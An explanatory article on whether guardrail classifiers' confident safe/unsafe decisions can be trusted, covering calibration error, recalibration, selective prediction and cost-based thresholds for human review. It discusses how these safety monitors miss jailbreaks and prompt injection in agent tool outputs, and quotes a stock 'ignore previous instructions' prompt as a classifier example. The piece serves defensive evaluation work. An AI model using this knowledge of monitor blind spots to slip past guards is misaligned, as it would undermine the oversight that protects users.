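# When a Safety Classifier's Confident Decisions Can Be Trusted: Calibration, Selective Prediction and Influence Diagnostics for Guardrail Models

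## What does a guardrail model's confidence score mean?

A guardrail model, or guard model, is a classifier that labels the text passing through an AI system as safe or unsafe. Developers pair it with a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, and use the label to decide whether a prompt reaches the LLM or a response reaches the user. Most guardrail models can also give a probability for the label they assign, called the confidence. Many systems act on a decision automatically when the confidence is high. Whether that is wise depends on how often the high-confidence decisions are right. The calculation that produces a confidence of 0.98 does not guarantee that 98 out of 100 decisions with that score are right.

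*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) divides the guard's job into two tasks that earlier moderation tools had combined: prompt classification, which judges the user's message before the LLM answers, and response classification, which judges the LLM's answer before the user sees it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant gives a harmful answer, advising the user to steal one from a zoo.

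Among later systems, *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) also checks documents that a system retrieves before answering, testing whether they are relevant to the question and whether they support the response. Agents, which are AI systems that call software tools on a user's behalf, are also exposed to prompt injection, because a web page or email that a tool returns may contain instructions planted by an attacker. The guard in *MAS-Guard* (2026) therefore intercepts tool calls and tool results, as well as user inputs and agent responses, before the system delivers or executes them. A study of runtime controls for agents, *guardscope* (2026), also counts programmable rule toolkits and components that redact sensitive data as guardrails. The questions here concern classifiers, because those are the guardrails that attach a probability to a label.

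### How a guard computes its score

An encoder classifier takes in a text and computes one raw number, a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* describes a guard of this type, a small model that labels prompts benign or malicious. Suppose the logits for a prompt are 1.2 for benign and 3.7 for malicious. Then $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$ and $e^{3.7} \approx 40.4$, and the probability of "malicious" is 40.4 / 43.8, or about 0.92. With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the logits. A difference of 2.5 gives 0.92, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. Scores near 0 or 1 are ordinary. The usage example in Meta's developer documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, prints 0.001 for "Hello, world!" and 1.000 for a prompt that begins by ordering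 the model to ignore previous instructions.

A generative guard is an LLM fine-tuned to write its verdict as text. Like any LLM, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, apply softmax to the logits of the label tokens alone, which is the same as dividing each label's probability by the sum of the two. If the guard gives "safe" a probability of 0.72 and "unsafe" 0.08, with the remaining 0.20 spread over the rest of the vocabulary, the normalised probability of "safe" is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. This score doesn't show how much probability the guard put on the two labels in total. A guard that put 0.009 on "safe" and 0.001 on "unsafe", and was therefore about to write something else, would also get 0.90.

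*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) uses a less common method. Its guard, LLaDA-Guard, estimates how probable the text would be if its label were "unsafe", and how probable if its label were "safe". Subtracting the logarithm of the second probability from that of the first gives a score $s$, and $1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts this score to a probability of "unsafe", so $s = 2.2$ gives 0.90. The conversion assumes that safe and unsafe inputs are equally common, which may not hold in real traffic.

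All these routes need access to the model's logits or probabilities, which many users never look at. *RePolicy* (2026) compared specialised guards using the score from ShieldGemma and the written verdicts from all the others. Liu and colleagues excluded commercial moderation services from their study because their scores are not easy to interpret as probabilities.

A guard's risk score is the probability of the harmful class, while its confidence is the probability of whichever label it chose. The "score" field described in *Prompt Guard 2*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, holds the risk score. A prompt with a risk score of 0.02 gets the label "safe" with confidence 0.98, so a low risk score can accompany a very confident decision.

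Neither number is a measured frequency. Softmax returns probabilities that sum to 1 for any input, even an empty one. When Liu and colleagues gave the original Llama Guard a prompt containing only a space, it assigned "safe" a probability of 75.5%. When the prompt was only the word "unsafe", that probability was 18.2%, though the word alone asks for nothing harmful.

### Two errors and a threshold

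A guard can make two kinds of error: it can label harmful content "safe" (missed harm, or a false negative) or label benign content "unsafe" (a wrongful block, or a false positive). The system blocks an input when its risk score reaches the decision threshold, so raising the threshold reduces wrongful blocks but increases missed harm.

The usual default threshold is 0.5, but people who run guardrail models change it. A developer using the name Euanyu set the threshold for *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M-GEOInjection*, a fine-tuned version of Meta's classifier, at 0.9808 to block at most 2% of benign prompts in the development data. At that setting, a prompt with a risk score of 0.95 passes as benign, so the system acts on a decision whose confidence, strictly computed, is only 0.05. Published tests mostly keep the threshold at 0.5, where confidence always lies between 0.5 and 1, and the definitions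 below assume this.

A confident error is a wrong decision with confidence above a stated threshold, commonly 0.9, which Lek and colleagues use. A confident miss is a confident error that labels harmful content "safe". Human reviewers won't see it if the system sends them only low-confidence decisions.

### Calibration and ranking

A guard is well calibrated when its stated confidence agrees with the observed share of correct decisions: among decisions with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ decisions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

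$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In an example with 100 decisions, 80 have an average confidence of 0.97, and 72 of those are right (0.90). The other 20 have an average confidence of 0.65, and 14 are right (0.70). Expected calibration error (ECE) weights the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin by the bin's share of decisions, which gives 0.8 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.066. The model is overconfident in the top bin and underconfident in the lower one, and ECE counts both as error. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models and found that they tended to be overconfident.

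The Brier score is computed without bins, as the average of $(\hat p - y)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the risk score and $y$ is 1 for harmful content and 0 for benign. A harmful prompt with a risk score of 0.01 adds 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Negative log-likelihood averages $-\ln$ of the probability given to the true label. The same prompt adds 4.6 to it, and because it has no upper limit, it penalizes confident errors more heavily. Lek and colleagues use both as measures of calibration. Both also improve when a guard gets better at telling harmful content from benign, so a lower value does not by itself prove better calibration.

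Ranking is a separate property that describes how well a score places correct decisions above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For confidence, it equals the chance that a randomly drawn correct decision has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every correct decision scores higher than every wrong one.

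Developers of guard models usually report a different AUROC, the probability that a harmful input gets a higher risk score than a benign one. This measures how well the guard separates harmful inputs from benign ones, but it doesn't identify which of the guard's decisions are mistakes. A guard can also have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks when its threshold is set to block few benign prompts. On Meta's private benchmark, the first version of Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.987 but caught only 21.2% of attacks when the threshold was set to block 1% of benign prompts. The second version's AUROC was only 0.011 higher, at 0.998, but it caught 97.5% of attacks at the same false-positive rate.

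Calibration and ranking can come apart completely. Imagine two guards that each get 90 of 100 decisions right.

- Guard A has confidence 0.90 on every decision. Its calibration is perfect (ECE of 0) and its confidence is useless for finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.5.
- Guard B has confidence 0.99 on its 90 correct decisions and 0.95 on its 10 wrong ones. With ten equal bins everything lands in the top bin, where average confidence is 0.986 and accuracy 0.90, so the ECE is 0.086. Its AUROC is 1.

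Guard B is more useful because its errors all score 0.95. A user who notices this can accept the decisions at 0.99, review those at 0.95, and catch every error. Guard B's scores are also easy to recalibrate, whereas Guard A's scores don't rank its correct decisions above its errors. Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on when models should abstain, that recalibration cannot correct ranking errors if it preserves the order of the scores.

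Real guardrail models can show a similar pattern. In tests by Lek and colleagues, ShieldGemma 2B scored 90.9 out of 100 on one response dataset by area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks harmful responses above harmless ones across all thresholds. At the fixed threshold of 0.5, it scored 26.2 by F1, which combines the share of harm caught with the share of blocks that are justified. The order of its scores was informative, but their absolute values were badly placed for that threshold.

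### Acting on some decisions and not others

Selective prediction makes use of the ranking. The system computes a reliability score for each decision, acts when the score reaches a cut-off, and otherwise abstains, which might mean passing the case to a person or a larger model. The simplest reliability score is the confidence itself. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system acts. Selective risk is the error rate among those decisions:

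$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong decisions acted on}}{\text{all decisions acted on}}$$

Raising the cut-off lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if the scores rank decisions well. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, and the area under it (AURC) summarizes performance across all cut-offs (lower is better). Guards A and B have the same accuracy but different curves. Guard A gives every decision the same score, so it can only abstain at random. Its curve is flat at 10%, and its AURC is 0.10. Guard B's curve stays at zero until coverage passes 90% and then climbs to 10%, for an AURC of about 0.005.

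### Ten thousand prompts

These measures pool all decisions, which can mislead badly for safety traffic because most of it is benign. Suppose a guard handles 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. With confidence above 0.9, it allows 9,500 benign prompts and 15 harmful ones, and blocks 60 harmful prompts and 40 benign ones. Its confidence on the remaining 385 is lower.

| Decision | Benign prompts | Harmful prompts | Share correct |
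|---|---|---|---|
| Confident "safe" | 9,500 | 15 | 99.8% |
| Confident "unsafe" | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Confidence of 0.9 or below | 360 | 25 | |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 | |

Of the 9,515 confident "safe" decisions, 99.8% are correct, so someone relying on a single one faces about a 1 in 630 chance that it is wrong. But someone responsible for keeping harm out also needs to know the share of harmful prompts that the guard confidently lets through, which is 15% (15 prompts).

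The 99.8% figure may be less impressive than it looks, because 99% of this traffic is safe. A program that labelled every prompt "safe" with confidence 0.99 would be right 99% of the time and have an ECE of zero, but it would not stop any unsafe prompts.

Pooling also hides how often confident blocks are wrong. If the system acts on every confident decision, coverage is 96% and selective risk is 55 / 9,615, or about 0.6%. If those decisions have an average confidence of 0.99, they add less than half a percentage point to the ECE. These figures would satisfy an operator, even though 40% of the confident blocks are mistakes. Trust should therefore be assessed separately for "safe" and "unsafe" decisions, and the assessment of "safe" decisions should also include the share of all harmful content that they let through.

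### When the traffic changes

Every figure above describes a guard on a particular stream of inputs. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit or test a guard and the data it receives in use. The three kinds of shift affect confident decisions differently.

The inputs can change while the standard for labelling them stays the same (covariate shift). According to *AgentRedBench* (2026), Llama Guard, WildGuard and two other well-known guards were trained on chat-style data, not tool outputs, so an agent that runs one of them on the text of a web page is giving it text unlike its training data. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) presents Meta's encoder guard as a detector of attacks in both user inputs and tool outputs, but Meta warns that detection varies with an application's mix of inputs and recommends fine-tuning on local data. Inputs can also shift when a new LLM produces the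 responses that the guard checks, because their style differs from that of the responses in the guard's training data. Jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around safety measures, can cause a shift too.

The share of harmful traffic can also change (label shift), which changes how often the guard's confident decisions are correct even if its weights and its treatment of each type of prompt stay the same. If the harmful share in the example rises from 1% to 10%, as it might during an organised attack, the guard confidently allows 150 harmful prompts and about 8,636 benign ones. The share of confident "safe" decisions that are correct falls from 99.8% to 98.3%, while the share of confident blocks that are correct rises from 60% to 94%.

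Lek and colleagues note that the true proportion of harmful inputs in real use is often unknown. This matters for scores like LLaDA-Guard's, which assume that harmful and safe inputs are equally common. When half of inputs are harmful, a score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 that an input is harmful. If only 1% are harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, a probability of about 0.08.

Finally, the correct label for the same text can change (concept shift), usually because the policy does. A guard that takes the policy as input may be able to follow such a change. Llama Guard's input includes a list of forbidden categories, and to make the model respect that list, Inan and colleagues altered some training examples by deleting the categories that the text violated and switching the label to "safe". An encoder trained on one fixed policy cannot follow the change, so it keeps giving the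 same answers with the same confidence. Operators can detect changed inputs by comparing new texts with old ones, but a policy change alters neither the texts nor a fixed-policy guard's scores, so they need fresh labels to find the confident decisions that are now wrong.

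## How well calibrated are guardrail models, and does recalibration help?

In 2024, Liu and colleagues were the first to systematically measure the calibration of guard models. They ran nine open models on 12 public datasets, reduced every verdict to safe or unsafe, and computed expected calibration error (ECE) with 15 bins. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 0.144, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 0.114. Liu and colleagues regard an ECE above 0.10 as poor, so they would count every guard as poorly calibrated on average for both prompts and responses.

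ECE varied widely between datasets. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 0.090 on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 0.681 on HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests. On WildGuardMix, which has 971 benign prompts and 754 harmful ones, it missed 60.9% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the benign ones. Llama Guard 2 and 3 also erred mostly towards "safe". Most predictions from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on this dataset had confidence above 0.9. Liu and colleagues conclude that the Llama Guard family is overconfident mostly in "safe" predictions, which leads to confident misses. They found MD-Judge and NVIDIA's two Aegis guards less prone to overconfidence.

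Calibration was worse on jailbreak prompts. WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8 out of 100 on a set of HarmBench attacks, but its ECE was 0.349. The three Llama Guards had ECEs from 0.462 to 0.693. All nine guards had an ECE of 0.308 or less when they judged the responses to those attacks. Attack prompts are often long, so Liu and colleagues split them into three length groups to see whether length was the cause. ECE stayed high in all three, and they attribute the poor calibration to the jailbreak wording itself.

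Llama Guard's ECE also varied with the LLM that wrote the responses. It was 0.105 on responses from Llama 2 and 0.494 on responses from Solar.

These figures are rough because each group has only 33 to 69 responses, and ECE tends to be too high on small samples. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of LLMs used as moderators, pools its datasets for that reason. However, the moderator with the lowest pooled ECE in that benchmark also missed the most harm.

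Guard models have trouble classifying responses partly because the prompt also affects their verdicts. Liu and colleagues replaced the response with a single space, which is harmless whatever the user asked. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 0.629 when the prompt was safe and 0.164 when it was unsafe. In a similar test of newer guards, Lek and colleagues used 250 pairs, each with the same safe response attached to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for prompts and responses.

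### Newer guards

Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards on datasets absent from all of their own training. The table shows six of the guards. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is averaged over six datasets. The averages for ECE and negative log-likelihood (NLL) also include a seventh, which contains only harmless prompts.

| Guard | AUPRC (higher is better) | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
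| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.088 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.095 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.109 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.138 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.814 | 0.258 | 0.63 |

Qwen3Guard is the best of the 13 guardrail models at ranking harmful content above benign content, but its ECE is well above that of Llama Guard 3, which is much worse at ranking. A developer who chose by AUPRC alone would pick Qwen3Guard and get less reliable confidence scores than Llama Guard 3 gives.

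Llama Guard 4's NLL is worse than the 0.69 that a program would get by giving every input a risk score of 0.5. Its ECE does not show this. A modest number of extremely confident errors can produce such an average, because a harmful prompt with a risk score of one in a million adds 13.8 to the sum before averaging.

LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average ECE, 0.0875, but it has the lowest ECE on only one of the seven datasets. On OpenAI's moderation data, its ECE is 0.160, compared with 0.071 for Llama Guard 3.

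Lek and colleagues also measured the share of all examples that a guard misclassified with confidence above 90%. Their plot, which doesn't print the rates, shows that LLaDA-Guard is low on both this measure and ECE, and that Qwen3Guard is substantially higher on both. Because the measure divides by all examples, a guard that is rarely confident can have a low rate even if many of its confident decisions are wrong. Suppose one guard is confident about 95 of 100 inputs and wrong on 5 of those, while another is confident about 20 and wrong on 4. The second has the lower rate, 4% against 5%, but a larger share of its confident decisions are wrong, 20% against about 5%.

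Expected calibration error (ECE) values from different studies are hard to compare. Llama Guard 3 has an ECE of 0.139 on OpenAI's dataset in Liu and colleagues' paper, but 0.071 in Lek and colleagues'. WildGuard's ECE on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, is 0.198 in Liu and colleagues' paper and 0.080 in Lek and colleagues'. Differences in input formatting, binning or how probabilities were extracted might explain these gaps, but neither paper establishes the cause.

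### Four ways to recalibrate

Recalibration adjusts the guard's scores after it produces them, without changing the guard itself. The methods are easiest to compare in terms of the difference between the guard's two logits, $d = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}$. The risk score is $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, the label is "unsafe" when $d$ is positive, and the confidence is $\sigma(|d|)$.

**Temperature scaling** divides both logits by one positive number $T$:

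$$\hat r = \sigma(d/T)$$

A value of $T$ above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. With $T = 2$, a logit difference of 5 shrinks to 2.5 and a confidence of 0.993 becomes 0.924. The developer runs the guard on a labelled validation set and picks the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL. A small set can be enough because $T$ is the only number to fit.

**Platt scaling** fits a slope and an offset:

$$\hat r = \sigma(a\,d + b)$$

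This is a logistic regression with the guard's score as its only input. It is fitted by minimising NLL, as before, on labelled examples of both benign and harmful content. The offset $b$ corrects a guard that is biased towards one label. It can also account for a known change in the share of harmful traffic. If that share falls from 50% to 1%, the correction adds $\ln(1/99)$, or about −4.6, to $d$.

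**Isotonic regression** fits a non-decreasing step function instead of a fixed formula. Suppose five validation prompts have risk scores of 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97, and the second, fourth and fifth are harmful. The observed outcomes are then 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.5. The result, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, is the non-decreasing sequence with the smallest squared error. Isotonic regression can fit any monotone distortion, but it needs far more labelled data than the other methods. In this example, it maps a score of 0.90 to a probability of 1 based on only two prompts.

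**Contextual calibration** needs no labels at all. The developer runs the guard on an input without content, such as a space, and treats any preference for one label as bias. Dividing each label's probability by its probability on the blank input, then rescaling the two to sum to 1, gives

$$\hat r = \sigma(d - d_0)$$

where $d_0$ is the logit difference for the blank input. The correction is therefore an offset, with its size read off from a single run. The developer must be able to see the guard's probabilities and use its instruction prompt.

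### What the corrections achieved

Liu and colleagues tested temperature scaling and contextual calibration, but not Platt scaling or isotonic regression. They fitted each temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts whose safe examples resemble unsafe ones, and used it on every benchmark. The table gives average ECE for five of the guards.

| Guard | Prompts: original | Temperature | Contextual | Responses: original | Temperature | Contextual |
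|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.263 | 0.258 | 0.227 | 0.194 | 0.191 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.232 | 0.205 | 0.302 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.306 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.188 | 0.183 | 0.208 |
| MD-Judge | | | | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.333 |

None of these corrections brings a guard's average ECE below 0.10. The prompt average overstates the already small gains from temperature scaling because it includes XSTest, the dataset used for fitting. Llama Guard's ECE fell from 0.205 to 0.094 on XSTest, but its average over the other six prompt datasets fell only from 0.298 to 0.291.

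A temperature fitted on data similar to the test set did better. Liu and colleagues fitted one on 100 labelled examples from WildGuardMix's training set, which cut Llama Guard's ECE on that dataset's test prompts from 0.286 to 0.199. The temperature fitted on 450 XSTest examples had cut it only to 0.260. For Llama Guard 3, the WildGuardMix temperature cut ECE from 0.205 to 0.164. Both models' calibration error was still large.

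WildGuard's result under contextual calibration shows how an offset can go wrong. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 0.995 probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199 (0.995/0.005) for every prompt, and any prompt with an original risk score above 0.005 becomes "unsafe". ECE dropped to 0.001 on HarmBench and 0.002 on SimpleSafetyTests, but both contain only harmful prompts, so a program that confidently blocked everything would do as well. On OpenAI's dataset, where 69% of prompts are benign, ECE rose from 0.338 to 0.587.

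Batch calibration failed in the opposite way. This variant estimates the bias from the guard's average prediction over a batch of unlabelled inputs. If the whole batch is harmful, a good guard's average leans towards "unsafe", and the method corrects for this as if it were bias, pushing scores towards "safe". On SimpleSafetyTests, it raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 0.076 to 0.249.

Calibration on jailbreak prompts remained poor after every correction. For Llama Guard 2, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.596 to 0.576, and contextual calibration reduced it to 0.350. Some of the larger gain probably comes from contextual calibration shifting predictions towards "unsafe", which helps on any collection of attacks.

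### Why temperature cannot expose a confident error

Even a perfect temperature would leave an operator with the same problem. After scaling, a decision's confidence is $\sigma(|d|/T)$. The function $\sigma$ always increases and $T$ is positive, so for any two decisions

$$|d_1| > |d_2| \;\Longrightarrow\; \sigma(|d_1|/T) > \sigma(|d_2|/T)$$

If decision 1 is wrong, decision 2 is right, and the wrong one had the higher confidence before scaling, it still has the higher confidence afterwards. The AUROC for finding errors stays the same, and so does the risk-coverage curve. (This holds for two classes. With three or more, temperature can change the order.)

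Temperature scaling does change how many decisions clear a fixed confidence threshold. With $T = 2$, a decision needs an original confidence of 0.988 to reach 0.9 after scaling. An operator could accept exactly the same decisions by leaving the scores alone and raising the threshold to 0.988.

An offset can change how decisions rank by confidence. Suppose a guard lets a harmful prompt through with $d = -3$, a confidence of 0.953, and correctly blocks another with $d = 2.5$, a confidence of 0.924, so the error ranks higher. Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and $b = 1.5$ moves the two values to −1.5 and 4, which lowers the error's confidence to 0.818 and raises the correct block's to 0.982. The guard was biased towards "safe", and the offset lowered the confidence in all its "safe" verdicts. The offset also moved the decision boundary, so prompts with $d$ between −1.5 and 0 switch from "safe" to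 "unsafe".

Separate thresholds for the two labels do the same job without any recalibration. Let $\tau$ be the required confidence after Platt scaling, and $t = \ln(\tau/(1-\tau))$. The system accepts a block when $a d + b \ge t$ and a pass when $a d + b \le -t$, which in terms of the original score means

$$d \ge \frac{t-b}{a} \quad\text{for "unsafe"}, \qquad d \le -\frac{t+b}{a} \quad\text{for "safe"}$$

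With $\tau = 0.9$ and the values above, the operator would accept blocks with an original confidence of at least 0.668, but passes only with at least 0.976. Conversely, setting $a = 1$, $b = (s-u)/2$ and $t = (s+u)/2$ reproduces any pair of positive thresholds on $|d|$, with $u$ for blocks and $s$ for passes.

Neither method can reorder decisions that share a label. Applying a positive slope and an offset preserves the order of the "safe" verdicts, so a harmful prompt at $d = -6$ still ranks as more confidently safe than a benign one at $d = -5$. Isotonic regression can at most merge the two into a tie. Distinguishing a harmful prompt that was confidently labeled safe from benign prompts with similar scores requires information that the original score does not contain.

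### Changing the score itself

LLaDA-Guard's score compares how probable the text is under each label. To estimate the two probabilities, the model hides a random 15% of the tokens and predicts them under each label, then averages the log-probabilities over three such masks. Because the whole text contributes to the score, a single alarming phrase should have less weight. Lek and colleagues checked this by revealing prompts a little at a time. Other guards' risk scores often jumped to near certainty when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's rose more gradually.

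It is hard to tell how much of LLaDA-Guard's better calibration comes from its reconstruction method. When Lek and colleagues made the same trained model predict the label directly, average F1 over five datasets fell by about four percentage points, but they give no calibration figures for that version. They also compared LLaDA-Guard with the raw scores of other guards, and fitting a temperature to each of those guards might have narrowed the gap. The method also takes more compute, since it needs six reconstructions where an ordinary guard needs one pass. The tests covered only English text with binary labels.

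Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, changed the question that the score answers. Their guard watches the first few tokens of an LLM's answer and estimates the probability that the finished answer will be unsafe. To make a training target, they stop the LLM after $k$ tokens, let it complete the answer 16 times, and have a judge model label each completion $R^{(n)}$ as unsafe (1) or safe (0):

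$$\tilde C_k = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{n=1}^{16} J\bigl(R^{(n)}\bigr)$$

If 4 of the 16 completions are unsafe, the target is 0.25. ProbGuard takes the prompt and the LLM's probabilities for the 50 most likely tokens at each step as input, so it works only where those probabilities are available.

Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard against 13 other methods on answers from three LLMs to prompts from three datasets. After ten tokens, on Qwen3-8B's answers to one dataset, ProbGuard had an ECE of 0.025 and a Brier score of 0.014. The best competitor, a version of Qwen3Guard built to monitor answers as they appear, had 0.098 and 0.115. ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations of LLM and dataset, and the lowest ECE in eight.

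Those margins overstate ProbGuard's advantage because the test scored every method against the target that ProbGuard was trained to predict. Guards such as Llama Guard 3 learned instead to label text as safe or unsafe. If a user asks for help building a bomb and the LLM refuses in all 16 completions, the target is 0. A guard that gives the request a risk score of 0.99 has judged it correctly, but the test counts that score as almost the largest possible error. The same judge model also produced the targets for both training and testing, so ProbGuard could score better by repeating the judge's mistakes. On one dataset, the judge wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe responses.

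An ablation supports this reading. Huang and colleagues retrained ProbGuard on the text of the answer, without the token probabilities. On the same Qwen3-8B data, its Brier score was 0.016 and its ECE 0.018, close to the full version's scores and much better than the competitors'. Most of the gain on this data seems to come from training on the target.

The target may still be right for deciding whether to stop an answer midway. Against six jailbreak methods on AdvBench, ProbGuard cut the average attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 53.8% to 0.8%, while Llama Guard 3 cut it to 3.7%. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so the test did not measure how many harmless answers ProbGuard would have cut off.

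### Reasoning before the verdict

Some guards write out their reasoning before they give a label. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared the same models with and without this step. Across nine datasets, Llama-3-8B fine-tuned as a safety classifier had an average accuracy of 80.6% with reasoning and about 77% without. But when the threshold was set so that it wrongly blocked at most 1% of benign content, it caught on average 13.8% of harmful content with reasoning and 40.0% without.

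The XSTest responses are an extreme case. At the default threshold, the reasoning classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 17.9% of the harmless ones. When the threshold was set to allow only 1% false positives, it caught none of the harmful responses. Its false positives scored as high as its highest-scoring correct detections, so no threshold could remove the false positives and keep the detections.

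Chegini and colleagues traced this to the reasoning text. They interrupted the model after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe". In one example, the probability for a harmless prompt rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. The average over many false positives also rose steadily. Without reasoning, wrong answers more often had middling scores, which a strict threshold can filter out.

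How much reasoning lowers the catch rate depends on the model. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B caught 29.5% with reasoning and 31.8% without it. QwQ-32B, a model built for reasoning, caught 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% when the researchers suppressed it.

Recalibration can't recover the lost detections, because recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on the order of the risk scores. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling with a positive slope and contextual calibration all preserve that order.

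Asking the model to state its confidence as a number doesn't solve the problem either. *Safety-Flag* found stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities for every model it tested. Yet when Chegini and colleagues tested QwQ-32B without reasoning, stated confidence caught only 10.0% of harmful content at 1% false positives, compared with 30.6% for token probabilities. On several datasets it caught nothing. Models tend to state a few round values, so many inputs get the same number and an operator cannot set a fine threshold.

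For Qwen2.5-32B without fine-tuning, averaging the scores from the two modes gave an accuracy of 82.2%, slightly above either mode alone. At a 1% false positive rate, the average caught 33.0% of harmful content, compared with 24.1% for reasoning alone and 36.1% for direct classification. Averaging requires running the guard twice on every input.

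## How does selective prediction decide which decisions to act on?

A single confidence threshold of 0.9 treats a missed attack and a wrongful block as equally harmful, but few operators would agree. Chow's rule sets the thresholds according to how harmful each error is. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) cites C. K. Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition as an early source for classifiers that may abstain.

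### Thresholds from costs

Suppose a system can allow a prompt, block it or send it to a human reviewer, and that the reviewer always decides correctly. Let $p$ be the probability that the prompt is harmful, and let $C_m$, $C_b$ and $C_r$ be the costs of a miss, a wrongful block and a review. Allowing a prompt costs something only if it is harmful, and blocking it only if it is benign. The expected costs are therefore

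$$\text{allow: } p\,C_m \qquad \text{block: } (1-p)\,C_b \qquad \text{review: } C_r$$

Allowing is cheaper than review when $p\,C_m < C_r$, and blocking is cheaper than review when $(1-p)\,C_b < C_r$. Solving each for $p$ gives the rule:

$$\text{allow if } p < \frac{C_r}{C_m}, \qquad \text{block if } p > 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_b}, \qquad \text{otherwise review}$$

With losses of 100 for a miss, 5 for a wrongful block and 1 for a review, the thresholds are 1/100 = 0.01 and 1 − 1/5 = 0.80.

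| Probability of harm | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Cost of review | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 4.98 | 1 | Allow |
| 0.05 | 5 | 4.75 | 1 | Review |
| 0.50 | 50 | 2.5 | 1 | Review |
| 0.90 | 90 | 0.5 | 1 | Block |

The system should act on a "safe" label only when the classifier's confidence is above 0.99, but on an "unsafe" label when it is above 0.80. A uniform threshold of 0.9 is too lax for "safe" labels and too strict for "unsafe" ones.

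Without reviewers, the system would compare the costs of allowing and blocking directly. It should then block whenever $p$ exceeds 5/105, or about 0.048, which is far below the usual default of 0.5. With these costs, no prompt would be worth sending to a person if a review cost more than about 4.8, because the two thresholds would cross.

The threshold for blocking depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers are perfect. If reviewers miss 5% of the harmful prompts they see, a review costs $1 + 5p$ on average. The threshold for allowing barely moves, from 0.010 to 0.0105, but the threshold for blocking drops from 0.80 to 0.40, because sending a prompt to a reviewer is now riskier the more likely the prompt is to be harmful.

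### When probabilities matter and when order is enough

Chow's rule compares $p$ with fixed thresholds, so it works only if the guard's scores are calibrated. If a guard is overconfident and a temperature of 2 would correct it, about 9% of the prompts it gives a risk score of 0.01 are harmful. Allowing a prompt with that score has an expected loss of 9, nine times the loss from a review. To apply the rule to this guard's raw scores, the operator would have to allow only prompts scored below 0.0001 and block only those scored above 0.94.

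A low ECE is weak evidence that the scores are good enough for this purpose. With 15 equal bins, every decision with confidence above 0.933 falls in the same bin, whether the label is "safe" or "unsafe". The threshold of 0.01 corresponds to a confidence of 0.99, which is well inside that bin. Checking the scores near the threshold directly takes a lot of labelled data, because if 1% of the prompts at some score are harmful, a random sample of 100 of them has a 37% chance of containing no harmful prompts.

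Many operators are limited by the number of reviewers they have rather than by a price per review. If a team can check 500 allowed prompts a day, it should check the 500 with the highest risk scores. Recalibrating the scores without changing their order leaves the same 500 at the top, so the number of misses the team finds depends only on the ranking.

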